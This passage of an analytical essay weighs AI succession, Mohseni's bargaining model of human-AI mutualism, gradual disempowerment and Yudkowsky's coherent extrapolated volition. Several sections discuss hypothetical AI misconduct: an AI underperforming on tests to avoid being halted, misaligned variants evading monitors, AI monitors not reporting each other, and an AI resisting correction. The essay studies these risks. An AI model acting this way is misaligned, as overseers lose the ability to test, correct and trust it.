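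These demands fit badly with an evolutionary union. A transition succeeds by turning separate individuals into parts of a larger one, so the more fully it succeeded, the less might remain of the individuality Alexander wants to preserve. He also doubts that humans and AI would merge. People have never merged with swords or cars, although surgeons could implant a sword in someone's arm. In chess, teams of grandmasters and computers beat computers alone for about ten years, but then the human stopped adding anything.

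Alexander is uneasy even about a successor with everything on the list. He imagines a fleet of conscious, cultured aliens on its way to kill us and take Earth's resources. He thinks even Page would want humanity to fight back. In his view this wouldn't be bigotry, because the aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace us by force.

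### Taking the human side

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended something close to what Page complained about. In *The Human Prejudice*, he answers critics such as Peter Singer, who hold that favoring humans merely because they are human is a prejudice like racism. Williams agrees that humans have no special importance to the universe, but he argues that nothing does, because the universe has no point of view. Humans are more important *to us*, and we can say so without claiming that they matter more to the universe.

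He also argues that the supposed prejudices work differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they invented false claims, for example about intelligence. People who hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building send help for that reason alone. They don't first check whether those inside are rational or self-aware, and they aren't hiding a worse reason. Williams thinks they are acting on an ethical idea we already have, loyalty to one's species.

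To test this idea, Williams imagines benevolent aliens who are better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural autonomy leads to trouble, so they offer to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist. If the collaborators think every human attachment must be justified by principles any rational being could share, they might have to agree even if the aliens concluded that the universe would be better without us. Williams writes that the only question left at that point seems to be "Which side are you on?"

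Williams's aliens are a good test of the lineage account, though he was not writing about AI. They would leave human bodies and families alone, so the lineage would continue, and someone who cared only about the lineage would have no reason to resist. The resisters are defending a way of life. In the union that Rainey and Hochberg imagine, AI would manage people much as these aliens propose to, and most of the resisters would presumably object for the same reason.

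Lecture notes titled *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that a person can reject human privilege from a human point of view, without pretending to speak for the cosmos. That seems correct, so Williams shows that loyalty to humans is coherent, but not that everyone must have it. *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends him, lists further objections from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, including that species membership is arbitrary and that speciesism is more like racism than Williams admits. Loyalty also has limits. It may let parents save their own child first, but it doesn't let them rob the neighbors' children. Williams himself says that if creatures arrived who could argue with us, it would be a serious mistake to think the only question was how we should treat them. If AI systems turn out to have interests, loyalty to humans won't be a good enough reason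 to ignore those interests.

### Hanson's best reply

Hanson can answer that if we reject AI successors because their values will be strange to us, we seem to have the same reason to reject our own descendants five centuries from now. In Overcoming Bias' *AI is Acceleration*, he observes that descendants have always changed their values, often against their ancestors' wishes, and have always grown powerful enough to win most conflicts with them. Ancestors made great sacrifices for their descendants anyway. A devout farmer from 1500 might be appalled that his living descendants have abandoned his faith and his trade, but few of us think he should have prevented them from existing.

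He can make a similar reply about consciousness. We have almost no data on which physical systems are conscious, so every change to our bodies and surroundings carries some risk of losing it. On his view, AI would bring more such changes, and sooner, but it didn't create the risk.

The reply about values is strong because it rules out the demand that the future keep our present values, which no human future would meet either. But it doesn't answer the other items on Alexander's list. The farmer's sacrifices gave his descendants lives that were worth something to them, however oddly they turned out. An AI without experiences would have no such life, so a sacrifice for its sake would benefit nobody. The risk of losing consciousness also differs. Changing one's diet might in theory carry some such risk, but billions of people have changed theirs and gone on reporting experiences. We have no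 comparable reassurance about minds built on chips.

Speed matters too, though Hanson treats it as a minor question of timing. The farmer's descendants took some 20 generations to become what they are, and each generation brought up the next, argued with it and usually lived among people it understood. If AIs replaced humans within a few decades, this would happen to people who are alive now and had no such chance. Hanson's comparison with ordinary descent would be fair if, over several centuries, people came to know AIs that were clearly conscious, distinct from one another and fond of music, and freely chose to have fewer children and leave more of the world to the AIs. Someone could still object out of loyalty to humans, as Williams would allow, but could no longer complain that humanity had been pushed aside.

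## A bargaining test of mutual benefit

People can step aside freely only if they can refuse. Mohseni uses a mathematical model to test the common hope that AI will go on needing people, and that this need will preserve their ability to refuse and keep the relationship good for both sides. In the model, this hope fails once AI becomes capable enough, unless the AI also cares about people.

The hope comes in several versions. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task, because the amount of AI will always be limited. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, thinks people's interest in other people gives them a lasting advantage. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to remain subservient because people set its goals. Robin Hanson, who counts AIs among our descendants, would rely on laws that all parties accept to let people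 live on what they own, as retirees do. None of these requires AI to care about anyone, but the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argues that AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion and works out how much care it would take.

### Why a voluntary deal can leave people worse off

Suppose a man earns $40,000 a year fishing a lake, and then a company arrives with a fleet of trawlers. If the two can't agree, the fleet will take most of the fish and he will earn $15,000. The company offers him $20,000 a year to mend its nets, and he accepts. Both sides do better than they would have without the deal, but he earns half of what he did before the company came.

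The $40,000 is his baseline. The $15,000 is his disagreement point, which is what he gets if bargaining fails and the only amount that bargaining guarantees him. In the standard theory, which John Nash developed in the 1950s, two parties settle on the split that maximizes the product of their gains over their disagreement points. What either of them had before they met is not part of the calculation.

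Mutualism, however, requires each partner to do better than its baseline. Humans and AI could reach a peaceful, efficient agreement that both prefer to having none, and it still wouldn't be a mutualism if either did no better than its baseline. An AI can lower people's disagreement point, meaning how well off they would be without an agreement, without starting a war if it outbids them for land and energy.

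### The model in numbers

Mohseni's model has one unit of resources for humans and the AI to divide. Five quantities matter most:

- **x** is the share that humans get. The AI gets the rest.
- **s** is how productive resources are in human hands. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), so each extra bit of resources helps people less than the last.
- **κ** (kappa) is the AI's capability, the amount of its own goal that it achieves per unit of resources.
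- **θ** (theta) is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it would keep if people stopped contributing. At 0 it can do nothing without them, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
- **α** (alpha) is the AI's alignment, the weight it gives to the human payoff as opposed to its own goal. It runs from 0 to 1.

Before AI, humans have all the resources and s is 1, which gives them a baseline payoff of 0.632. Suppose AI then makes resources more productive, raising s to 5. People now need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. Mohseni calls this share x_h. Suppose also that human labor and institutions need a share of 0.1 to keep functioning.

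An AI with no alignment treats people as suppliers. It will give them at most what it would lose without them, which is a share of 1 − θ.

| AI independence (θ) | Most the AI would give | Human payoff at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.918 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.632 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.528 |

Exchange alone can therefore keep people above their baseline only while θ is below 0.8. The AI's capability doesn't affect this limit, because an AI that becomes ten times as capable gains ten times as much from human help but also achieves ten times as much alone.

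Bargaining may not produce a deal that benefits people, even when one is possible. Suppose the AI can do nothing without people but has nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it is more patient, and that a breakdown would leave people with half of their old payoff. The AI will then give them a share of 0.1, just enough to keep them working. Their payoff is 0.393, which is 38 percent below the baseline. When Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values, a mutually beneficial exchange was possible in 62 percent of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37 percent. These percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

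Competition would help because AIs would offer more for human cooperation. But no AI would offer more than 1 − θ, so competition can't help people who have nothing left to sell.

People also have leverage if they can damage the AI when bargaining fails. Against a fully independent AI with no alignment, they stay above their baseline only if they could destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. If they could destroy 30 percent today, that share would fall to 3 percent once the AI became ten times as capable, assuming the damage they can do stays the same. A relationship that rests on this threat alone isn't a mutualism anyway, because the AI would be better off if people didn't exist.

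### How much care would be enough

Once the AI is fully independent, any resources it leaves to people reduce how much of its own goal it achieves, so it will leave them enough only if it cares about them. If an AI with a capability of 100 gives people their 0.2 of the resources, it loses about 20 units of its goal and people get a payoff of 0.632. To accept that trade, the AI must value a unit of human payoff about 32 times as much as a unit of its own goal.

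In Mohseni's formula, alignment must exceed κx_h / (κx_h + 0.632). This threshold is about 0.76 when capability is 10 and 0.97 when it is 100. Alignment must exceed these values however the two sides bargain. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, the thresholds rise to 0.84 and 0.98.

The numbers depend on the units used to measure the AI's goal. If those units were ten times as large, a capability of 100 would become 10, and the required alignment would fall from 0.97 to 0.76 without any change in the world. So it would be a mistake to test an AI, score its alignment at 0.9 and compare that with the formula. But for any fixed choice of units, the required alignment approaches 1, or perfect alignment, as capability grows.

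An AI may also care about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. Mohseni shows that this counts for less than caring about welfare itself. If only half of the AI's nominal concern for human welfare tracks actual welfare, an alignment of 0.97 has the same effect as 0.94, which is no longer enough at a capability of 100.

### Bargaining with a partner that is getting stronger

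People could avoid a bad bargain by stopping the AI from becoming independent. In Mohseni's model, people can do this, but both sides can lose a great deal as a result. An AI that will be stronger next year can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so people may halt a transition that would have benefited everyone if the promise had been believable.

In one example, Mohseni raises the AI's capability from 2 to 100 between two periods and varies how independent and powerful it will be in the second. With no alignment, people halt needlessly in 65 percent of the cases. With an alignment of 0.8, they do so in 86 percent, because the better-aligned AI gives them a better first deal, so they have more to lose. The needless halts disappear only when alignment is almost perfect. Binding the AI to future terms would also solve the problem, but people would have to do it while they still had leverage,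 and the terms would have to hold even if the AI could later outthink whoever enforced them.

People also need to know when to halt an AI. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-meaning AI that values continuing to operate has a reason to do badly on tests. People who caught an AI hiding its ability would then learn little about its aims. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

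### Selection against generous AIs

So far this section has treated the AI as a single party. In practice developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, and a variant that shares more may be at a disadvantage. Suppose an aligned variant leaves people a share of 0.2 and keeps 0.8, while a misaligned variant tries to keep everything. Monitors catch the misaligned variant half the time and take away 30 percent of its resources. It therefore loses 15 percent on average and keeps 0.85, slightly more than the aligned variant's 0.8. If variants grow in proportion to what they keep, a misaligned variant that starts with 1 percent of the resources will have most of them after about 76 rounds.

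If monitors take half of its resources instead, the misaligned variant keeps only 0.75 and dies out. For the misaligned variant to die out, the average penalty must exceed the share that aligned AIs give away. A penalty can be any loss, including a developer retiring a model or a customer leaving.

Misaligned AIs are harder to suppress if AIs do the monitoring and misaligned ones don't report each other. Suppose monitors would catch 80 percent of offenders if all the monitors were honest, and the penalty is again half of the offender's resources. When misaligned variants make up 40 percent of the population, they lose an average of 24 percent of their resources and decline. When they make up 60 percent, they lose an average of 16 percent and take over. The tipping point is a 50 percent share of the population. Mohseni therefore wants monitors to come from outside the population they watch.

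This argument holds only if the number of copies of an AI depends on how many resources it keeps. Today developers decide which models to copy, and they can keep a model because it is generous. Mohseni accepts that this is closer to domestication than to natural selection. But a company that loses money on generous models may not choose them for long.

### Which people have the leverage

Humans aren't a single party either. If an AI needs technicians and several equally good groups of them are available, the groups will undercut each other until they earn no more than they would if bargaining failed. This happens no matter how much the AI needs technicians. Only people the AI can't replace with other people have leverage, such as those who jointly control the supply of advanced chips.

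Mohseni works through an example in which 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays above its baseline without any alignment until the AI is 92 percent independent. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when the AI is only half independent. The gap comes from assuming that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, so the example doesn't show how large the gap would really be. The example does show that humanity could gain on average while most people lose.

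The same problem arises if LeCun is right and AI remains a tool, because α then measures how much the people who control it care about everyone else.

### Will AI really stop needing people?

Much of this follows mathematically from the setup, so the main way to dispute it is to reject a premise. One premise, which Mohseni doesn't derive, is that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. New kinds of work for people might keep appearing, and then the AI might never become independent enough to end the exchange.

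Biology offers some hope too, since very unequal partners have stayed together for a long time. Cells have kept their mitochondria for well over a billion years, but only because they need them. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria entirely after acquiring another way to do their essential work. Similarly, most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Other weak partners survive because the stronger one controls their reproduction, as farmers do with cattle, but hardly anyone who hopes for a partnership with AI wants that arrangement for humans.

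Unlike horses, humans own property, vote and can foresee the problem. These are real advantages, but in the model they help only if they let humans make the AI worse off or shape what it cares about.

### Will it want everything?

The claim that alignment must become nearly perfect needs a further premise, which Mohseni calls insatiable goals. The premise is that as an AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth more and more to it relative to its worth to people. This fits an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible, but probably not one whose goal is to run one city's buses on time.

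The premise that the AI's goals are insatiable makes a large difference. Among the combinations in which the AI was very independent and powerful and conflict was very damaging for people, the median required alignment was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them. Nobody has shown that advanced AI will have insatiable goals. There is reason for concern because almost any open-ended goal is easier to achieve with more resources, but developers might be able to build systems whose goals have a natural stopping point.

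Growth could also reduce the share of resources that people need. If AI raised the productivity of resources in human hands from 5 to 50, people would need only 2 percent of them, instead of 20, to be as well off as before. At a capability of 100, the minimum alignment would then fall from 0.97 back to 0.76. This is the best reason to think the requirement may stay manageable. But an independent AI with no alignment has no more reason to give away 2 percent than 20, and there is a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs.

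Such an AI might also leave people alone if it could get what it wanted without touching anything of theirs. Mohseni agrees that people would then keep their baseline. They would live alongside the AI without mutualism, and their safety would depend on its never wanting what they have.

### The secretary who types more slowly

Smith's argument is the best-known case for continued human work. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026), he describes an investor who hires a secretary even though he types faster than she does, because his time is worth more spent on deals. Economists call this comparative advantage. Someone who is worse at every job can still be the better choice for some of them if they give up less by doing it.

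Smith applies this to AI. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Although the AI produces more than the human as a doctor, using it that way means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so the human should see the patient. Smith argues that cheaper computing doesn't change this, because a richer society will always find more valuable things for AI to do.

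The logic is sound, but it shows only that people add something. If the economy consisted of just the human doctor and the block of computing power, the total would be $2,200 with the doctor and $2,000 without her, so she adds about 9 percent. In Mohseni's terms, θ is about 0.91. An AI that kept the proceeds and didn't care about her would pay her at most that 9 percent. If she needed a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before, she would be worse off despite having a job. Smith assumes instead that humans own the AI and receive its profits, though he worries that this might change.

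Smith also names an exception that would undo the argument, which works because AI uses computing power and human brains don't. Both need energy, and if people could turn energy into computing power easily enough, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until others couldn't afford food. Smith says roughly this happened to horses. Their feed got cheaper, but the city land and human effort used to keep them became more valuable in other uses. He thinks governments would probably step in, and his 2026 clarification recommends some limit on the land and energy that data centers can take.

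Fortune (2026) reports a similar analysis by a Yale economist, who expects human skills to be worth the cost of the computing needed to replace them. In this analysis, if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, average wages end up higher than before, while labor's relative role shrinks. That condition leaves out land and energy, the resources Smith worries about.

### Trading with an AI that has rights

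Law might prevent conflict between people and AIs even if the AIs don't care about people. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations do. Under present law, a company has strong reason to shut down or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI has strong reason to resist. Each side does best by attacking first. Rights would allow them to make many small bargains instead, and the prospect of further trade would make peace more valuable to each side than winning a conflict.

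Salib and Goldstein's example is an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than any technician, but guiding the robots would take computing power it could use to find primes. So it hires people and gives them something in return, such as the formula for a vaccine. This works if the AI is short of chips. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would do better to take the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark". They add that a very capable AI might solve that problem by helping to build fusion reactors. They also accept that an AI with nothing to fear from people and nothing to gain from them would have no reason to trade.

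Their standard is lower than Mohseni's because they compare peace with war, not with life before AI. They imagine a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both do better under any peaceful split that gives each more than that. If the AI instead has a 90 percent chance of winning, people can expect only 8 percent from war and the AI 72 percent, so both sides would prefer a peace that gives people between 8 and 28 percent. If people need 20 percent to match their lives before AI, a peace that gives them between 8 and 20 percent is better than war for both sides but still leaves people worse off than before AI.

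Salib and Goldstein make a good case that AI rights could prevent a war. If that war would kill everyone, preventing it matters more than anything else in this comparison. They also consider that an AI could use its earnings to become too strong to need peace, and suggest that it should lose its rights if it uses its wealth to become more dangerous. That condition needs an enforcer, and Mohseni points out that once people have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself. If it is another AI, people depend on whether that AI cares about them, and a built-in constraint is a form of alignment.

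### Losing influence without a fight

People could also lose their leverage without ever bargaining with an AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they have always needed people to keep them running. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments pay for schools partly because they need skilled taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and replaces the soldiers, these reasons to serve people weaken, even if nobody repeals a law or plans a takeover.

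Their closest real example is the rentier state, which lives on revenue from a source such as oil and depends less on its citizens' taxes. Such states tend to answer less to their citizens, but this isn't inevitable. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them, although Norway still needed its citizens' work for almost everything else.

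The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and gives everyone an income, people can eat, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them. Aligning each AI with its user's instructions isn't enough either. Companies with perfectly obedient AIs could all still replace their workers because their competitors were doing so. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

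They distinguish two outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI has outcompeted them for land, energy and materials. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while losing their say over the direction of the economy and government. In the extreme case, people would resemble cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

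*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt because people who are losing their jobs can still vote for a while, and they might vote for measures such as the limits on data centers that Smith calls for. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence those votes. Whether voters or companies act faster is a political question that can't be settled with a model or an analogy with oil.

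### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

AI companies began arguing about this publicly in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that executives at other companies objected to a view they associated with Anthropic. Axios attributed that view to unnamed sources. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarizes it as a consensus among some employees that people will and should safely hand over authority to AI. Anthropic disputed this account and said it trains Claude to preserve human control.

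Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea that he wanted people to give up their free will "absurd". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his reply that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". That is a claim about rights, like the patient's right to refuse an operation, and it would hold even if AI governed better than people do.

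Amodei's rivals say much the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes Alexandr Wang of Meta rejecting a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman saying that curing cancer in exchange for "all agency and control" would be "a terrible sales pitch". The article also reports that Amodei predicted in late 2024 that AI systems "will be the leaders", and that in February he spoke of wanting to turn some safety-critical cases over to AI. Neither statement contradicts his denial, since the first is a forecast and the second concerns particular cases, but they help explain why people doubted it.

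Castro divides the dispute into two questions: whether machines should govern people, and whether they should do more of people's work and decision-making. The distinction is useful, but the second can lead to the first. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who keep the final vote while AI advises them on which laws to pass, drafts those laws and interprets existing ones for them. Together, these tasks make up a good part of governing.

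In Mohseni's model, AI becomes more independent with each task that people no longer need to do for it, whatever its seller says about human control. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that Amodei accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning and complained that some chief executives who call AI "just a tool" build the same products as everyone else. The complaint is reasonable, but it also applies to his own company. The Straits Times notes that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that each version speeds up work on the next. Amodei says limits may be needed on how far AI builds its successors. Such limits would do more to preserve human leverage than any slogan about AI.

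### What counts as doing well

The numbers above don't account for relative disempowerment. If people become richer but lose all influence, their payoff of 1 − e^(−sx) goes up, because it counts only the resources they have to live on, so this outcome would count as a success in the model. Smith, whose argument about jobs is among the most hopeful, also says in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026) that humanity's destiny is now mostly outside its control. The two positions are consistent, since people can have excellent jobs without having a say in how the world is run.

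Mohseni therefore tries a second version, in which people also value control, meaning the power to correct the AI. If they give control and consumption equal weight and had full control before AI, their baseline payoff is half of 0.632 plus half of 1, or 0.816. If the AI then gave them every resource in the world at a productivity of 5 but took away all control, their payoff would fall to about 0.50, leaving them much worse off by their own standard despite being enormously rich.

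This changes how much alignment people need. In the first version, an AI whose goal was easy to satisfy had little reason to take anything from them. Such an AI still has a reason to resist correction, which might stop it from pursuing its goal. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people stay above their baseline only if its alignment is at least ρg / (ρg + c). Here c is the weight people put on control, ρ (rho) is how likely they are to use full control to correct the AI, and g is how well the AI is achieving its goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

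If c is 0.5 and g is 1, an AI that people would correct one time in ten needs an alignment of about 0.17 to accept the oversight. It needs 0.5 if they would correct it half the time, and 0.67 if they would always correct it. The AI therefore has to be more aligned to accept better oversight. The formula doesn't include capability, so the required alignment doesn't approach 1 as AI improves. People who value control need some alignment even from an AI with modest goals, but they need nearly perfect alignment only if its goals are insatiable.

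The result depends heavily on c, which the model doesn't determine. Someone who cares only about comfort would set c at zero and might happily accept the rich life without control, while someone else would refuse it however rich it was. Most people had little control over their governments or employers before AI, so the assumption that humanity had full control fits the species better than it fits a farm laborer, who might reasonably ask for more say than she had in the baseline. The payoff could also include anything else that people turn out to value for its own sake, such as friendship or useful work.

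## Coherent extrapolated volition and the specification of human values

Mohseni's model has a term for how well people do, and someone has to decide what goes into it. Writing a list of what people value is the obvious method, but such lists tend to fail. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed instead that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on that.

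### What a list leaves out

Suppose a company builds an AI that keeps a woman's memories for her, and instructs it to serve her honesty, her happiness and her privacy. These goals soon conflict. When a friend asks what she thought of his wedding speech, the AI can supply her real opinion or help her spare his feelings, and the list doesn't rank the two. The meaning of privacy has also changed. It used to mean that other people couldn't read her diary, but an AI that records what she sees also records her friends, and the list doesn't cover their privacy. Nobody thought to include forgetting, either. The AI can replay every quarrel she has had with her husband, and she discovers how much their marriage had depended on forgetting them.

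Yudkowsky thinks a longer list won't solve this. People have hundreds of drives, so an AI that served ten of them perfectly would override the others whenever they conflicted with those ten, for example by keeping everyone safe at the cost of their liberty. And written principles guide people mainly because the reader already shares most of the writer's psychology. A child told to "be kind to Grandma" doesn't need another rule against locking her indoors for her own safety.

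His best-known example is boredom. If a future kept every human value except the dislike of repetition, its inhabitants might find the best available experience and repeat it identically until the stars burn out. They wouldn't complain, because they would no longer dislike repetition, but most people would think that such a future had lost nearly everything worthwhile. The fragility of value is the idea that losing one value can ruin a future that keeps all the others.

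Adding "avoid repetition" to the list wouldn't be enough. *In Praise of Boredom* points out that nobody would want to get bored with breathing, which is the same movement for decades. People want novelty in some things and not in others, and few could write down the rule. Competition wouldn't reliably restore what the list left out either. A machine that has to compete will explore as long as exploring is useful, but it could then settle on the best thing it has found and repeat that forever.

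The example assumes that the AI is powerful enough to reshape everything according to its list, and that nobody can correct the list afterward. A restaurant guide that ignores boredom does little harm, because people can stop using it when it keeps sending them to the same restaurant. So the fragility of value is a strong argument against giving a finished list to an AI that people can't overrule, but a much weaker one against a list that people keep revising.

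### What "extrapolated" means

Yudkowsky begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his decision. Fred's volition is what he would ask for if he knew better, and extrapolating it means predicting what that would be.

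Besides predicting what Fred would want if he knew more, the AI would predict what he would want if he could think faster and were more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred wants to kill a man named Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill. If he would be horrified by the plan once his hatred had faded, then killing Steve isn't part of his volition. Finally, the AI would predict how Fred would develop among other people rather than in isolation.

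Yudkowsky distinguishes the "human", which is what people are, from the "humane", which is what people, being human, wish they were. He wants the AI to serve the humane. Hume's examples of prejudice and selfishness are human, but under this proposal they would survive only if people still wanted them after reflection. The proposal therefore preserves people's authority to decide which of their traits to keep, rather than any particular trait. This authority is close to the right to set goals that Licklider's division of labor lacked.

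### What "coherent" means

An AI could in principle extrapolate only one person's volition. "Coherent" refers to combining everyone's. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a wish counts for more when people hold it strongly and don't contradict themselves, so unlike in a majority vote, a faint, confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. Where the AI can't predict what people would decide, it should leave their options open.

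Yudkowsky's proposal also makes it easier to justify stopping something than starting it. The further the AI extrapolates, the less people today would understand the result, and the weaker it becomes as a reason to act. If people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now follow, that would be a poor reason to fill the world with it, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying it. Yudkowsky began to doubt this rule before he finished the essay, because demanding broad agreement could also block improvements to the procedure.

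Yudkowsky intends coherent extrapolated volition only as a starting point. The AI would work out what people would want in its place and then replace itself with that, or shut down if they wouldn't want any such thing. He leaves aside how to build it, and predicting billions of minds may well be impossible. The goal is still worth examining, because anyone who claims that an AI serves people's "real" interests rather than their requests relies on some version of it.

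### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky would start the extrapolation with every living human and give the programmers no extra say. He asks what advice he would give al-Qaeda's members if they were writing the AI. He would urge them not to build their own convictions into it, and they would give him the same advice, so each side has a reason to include everyone.

It isn't obvious how to include everyone, though. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that extrapolated only what is in the baby's mind might turn the baby into a strange super-infant instead of a person. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease raise the same difficulty. He would let the extrapolated majority decide these cases, and also whether to give chimpanzees a say.

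By the same rule, an AI partner would have no vote at the start, even if it had interests of its own. That is hard to reconcile with mutualism, which has two parties. Mergers would also make people harder to count. If technicians could copy Ruth's finished brain components 200 times, the copies might reasonably expect 200 votes.

Most people might also remain selfish after all this reflection. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80 percent did, they might exclude the other 20 percent, or let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings. He still refuses to write in a bill of rights, because an AI can learn about rights only from people, and he expects that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He would consider appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop the AI.

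That is a good reason to distrust programmers who build rights into an AI, since they would again be making a list, but it offers little to the 20 percent. People want rights largely because they can't count on the majority, and reflection helps the minority only if it makes the majority kinder. A patient's right to refuse an operation, for example, doesn't depend on how everyone else would vote after thinking it over.

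### Three groups and no collective wish

Even kind and well-informed people might have no collective wish. Suppose that after full reflection humanity divides into three equal groups over whether people should rely on unaided memory, share memory with AI or delegate it fully to AI.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purists | A | B | C |
| Sharers | B | C | A |
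| Delegators | C | A | B |

The delegators want one accurate record, and they would rather have no AI memory than a mixture in which nobody knows who remembered what. Purists and delegators prefer A to B, purists and sharers prefer B to C, and sharers and delegators prefer C to A. Each option therefore loses to another by two to one, although each person's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

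If people vote on two options at a time, the order of the votes decides the result. When A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. When B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. When A faces C first, C wins and then loses to B. Whoever sets the order can therefore get any of the three outcomes, and in this case the AI might set it.

Yudkowsky answers that the AI must not force a result. He accepts that there may be nothing humanity can be said to want, and he would let programmers try only a few plausible definitions of "want" before giving up. He also counts how strongly people feel, which can break a cycle. Suppose everyone gives their first choice 10 points, their second 5 and their third 0. With one person from each group, every option totals 15. If the purist likes shared memory nearly as much as unaided memory and gives it 8 instead, shared memory wins with 18. But this result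 depends on whether one person's 8 means the same as another's, and there is no agreed way to check.

Reflection might also remove the cycle, since B would beat both alternatives if the delegators came to think that shared memory was better than unaided memory. Yudkowsky expects a good deal of convergence, partly because many disagreements rest on mistakes of fact. He also expects hatreds to cancel out, since two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, and goodwill to add up, since people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well. This second argument is more encouraging about wars than about memory, where the three groups can disagree without disliking anyone.

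Letting people choose for themselves seems right for private memories, but some decisions about memory are shared, such as what a court accepts as testimony and whether schools still train children to remember. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could arrive at individual choice but shouldn't start there, because a system built around separate individuals would have no way to revise the rules between them. Waiting also affects the outcome, because if employers prefer staff who have delegated everything, C will spread while the AI waits for humanity to decide.

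### The order of reflection

One person's values can also fail to converge. Suppose a man is deciding whether to replace his unaided memory with perfect recall. In one version of his reflection, he spends a year with perfect recall, then reads the diaries of people who lived without it, and they seem to him like patients describing their symptoms. In another, he first spends a year with his daughter after her husband's death and watches her grief fade. When he then tries perfect recall, he finds it cruel. Both versions learn the same facts and make no errors in logic, but only the first wants to keep perfect recall.

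The question of what he would want if he knew everything therefore has two answers, one for each order of reflection. He could choose between them by asking which order he trusts now, but he may be undecided about that too. He could ask which order a wiser version of himself would recommend, but each version will probably recommend the order that produced him, just as people who have joined a cult say that it opened their eyes.

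Yudkowsky recognizes part of this problem. He says that nobody can define wisdom by asking what they would think if they were wiser, so the procedure has to start from the person as he is and proceed in steps. He calls the range of possible outcomes "spread", and he wants the AI to hold back when the spread is large. That works as long as the different versions of the person agree on something. Hardly any version of this man would want someone to erase his daughter's memories without asking her, and an AI could act on that with some confidence. But his versions may disagree about how closely to join with AI.

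He could also treat these imagined selves as advisers, not authorities. He would listen to both and then decide, and deciding would be part of becoming one kind of man rather than the other. In that case, an AI that calculated his answer for him, even perfectly, would have taken over something he needed to do himself.

### Advisers who know everything

The idea of consulting a better-informed self is older than AI. Henry Sidgwick discussed a version in the nineteenth century, and many philosophers have since held that what is good for a person is whatever she would want for herself if she were fully informed. David Enoch asked why people who hold this view should require her to be informed. People keep a watch's battery charged so that the watch tracks the time, which doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, charging the battery wouldn't make the watch more accurate.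 Similarly, if something is good for a person because she wants it, it isn't clear why her wants should have to be better informed first.

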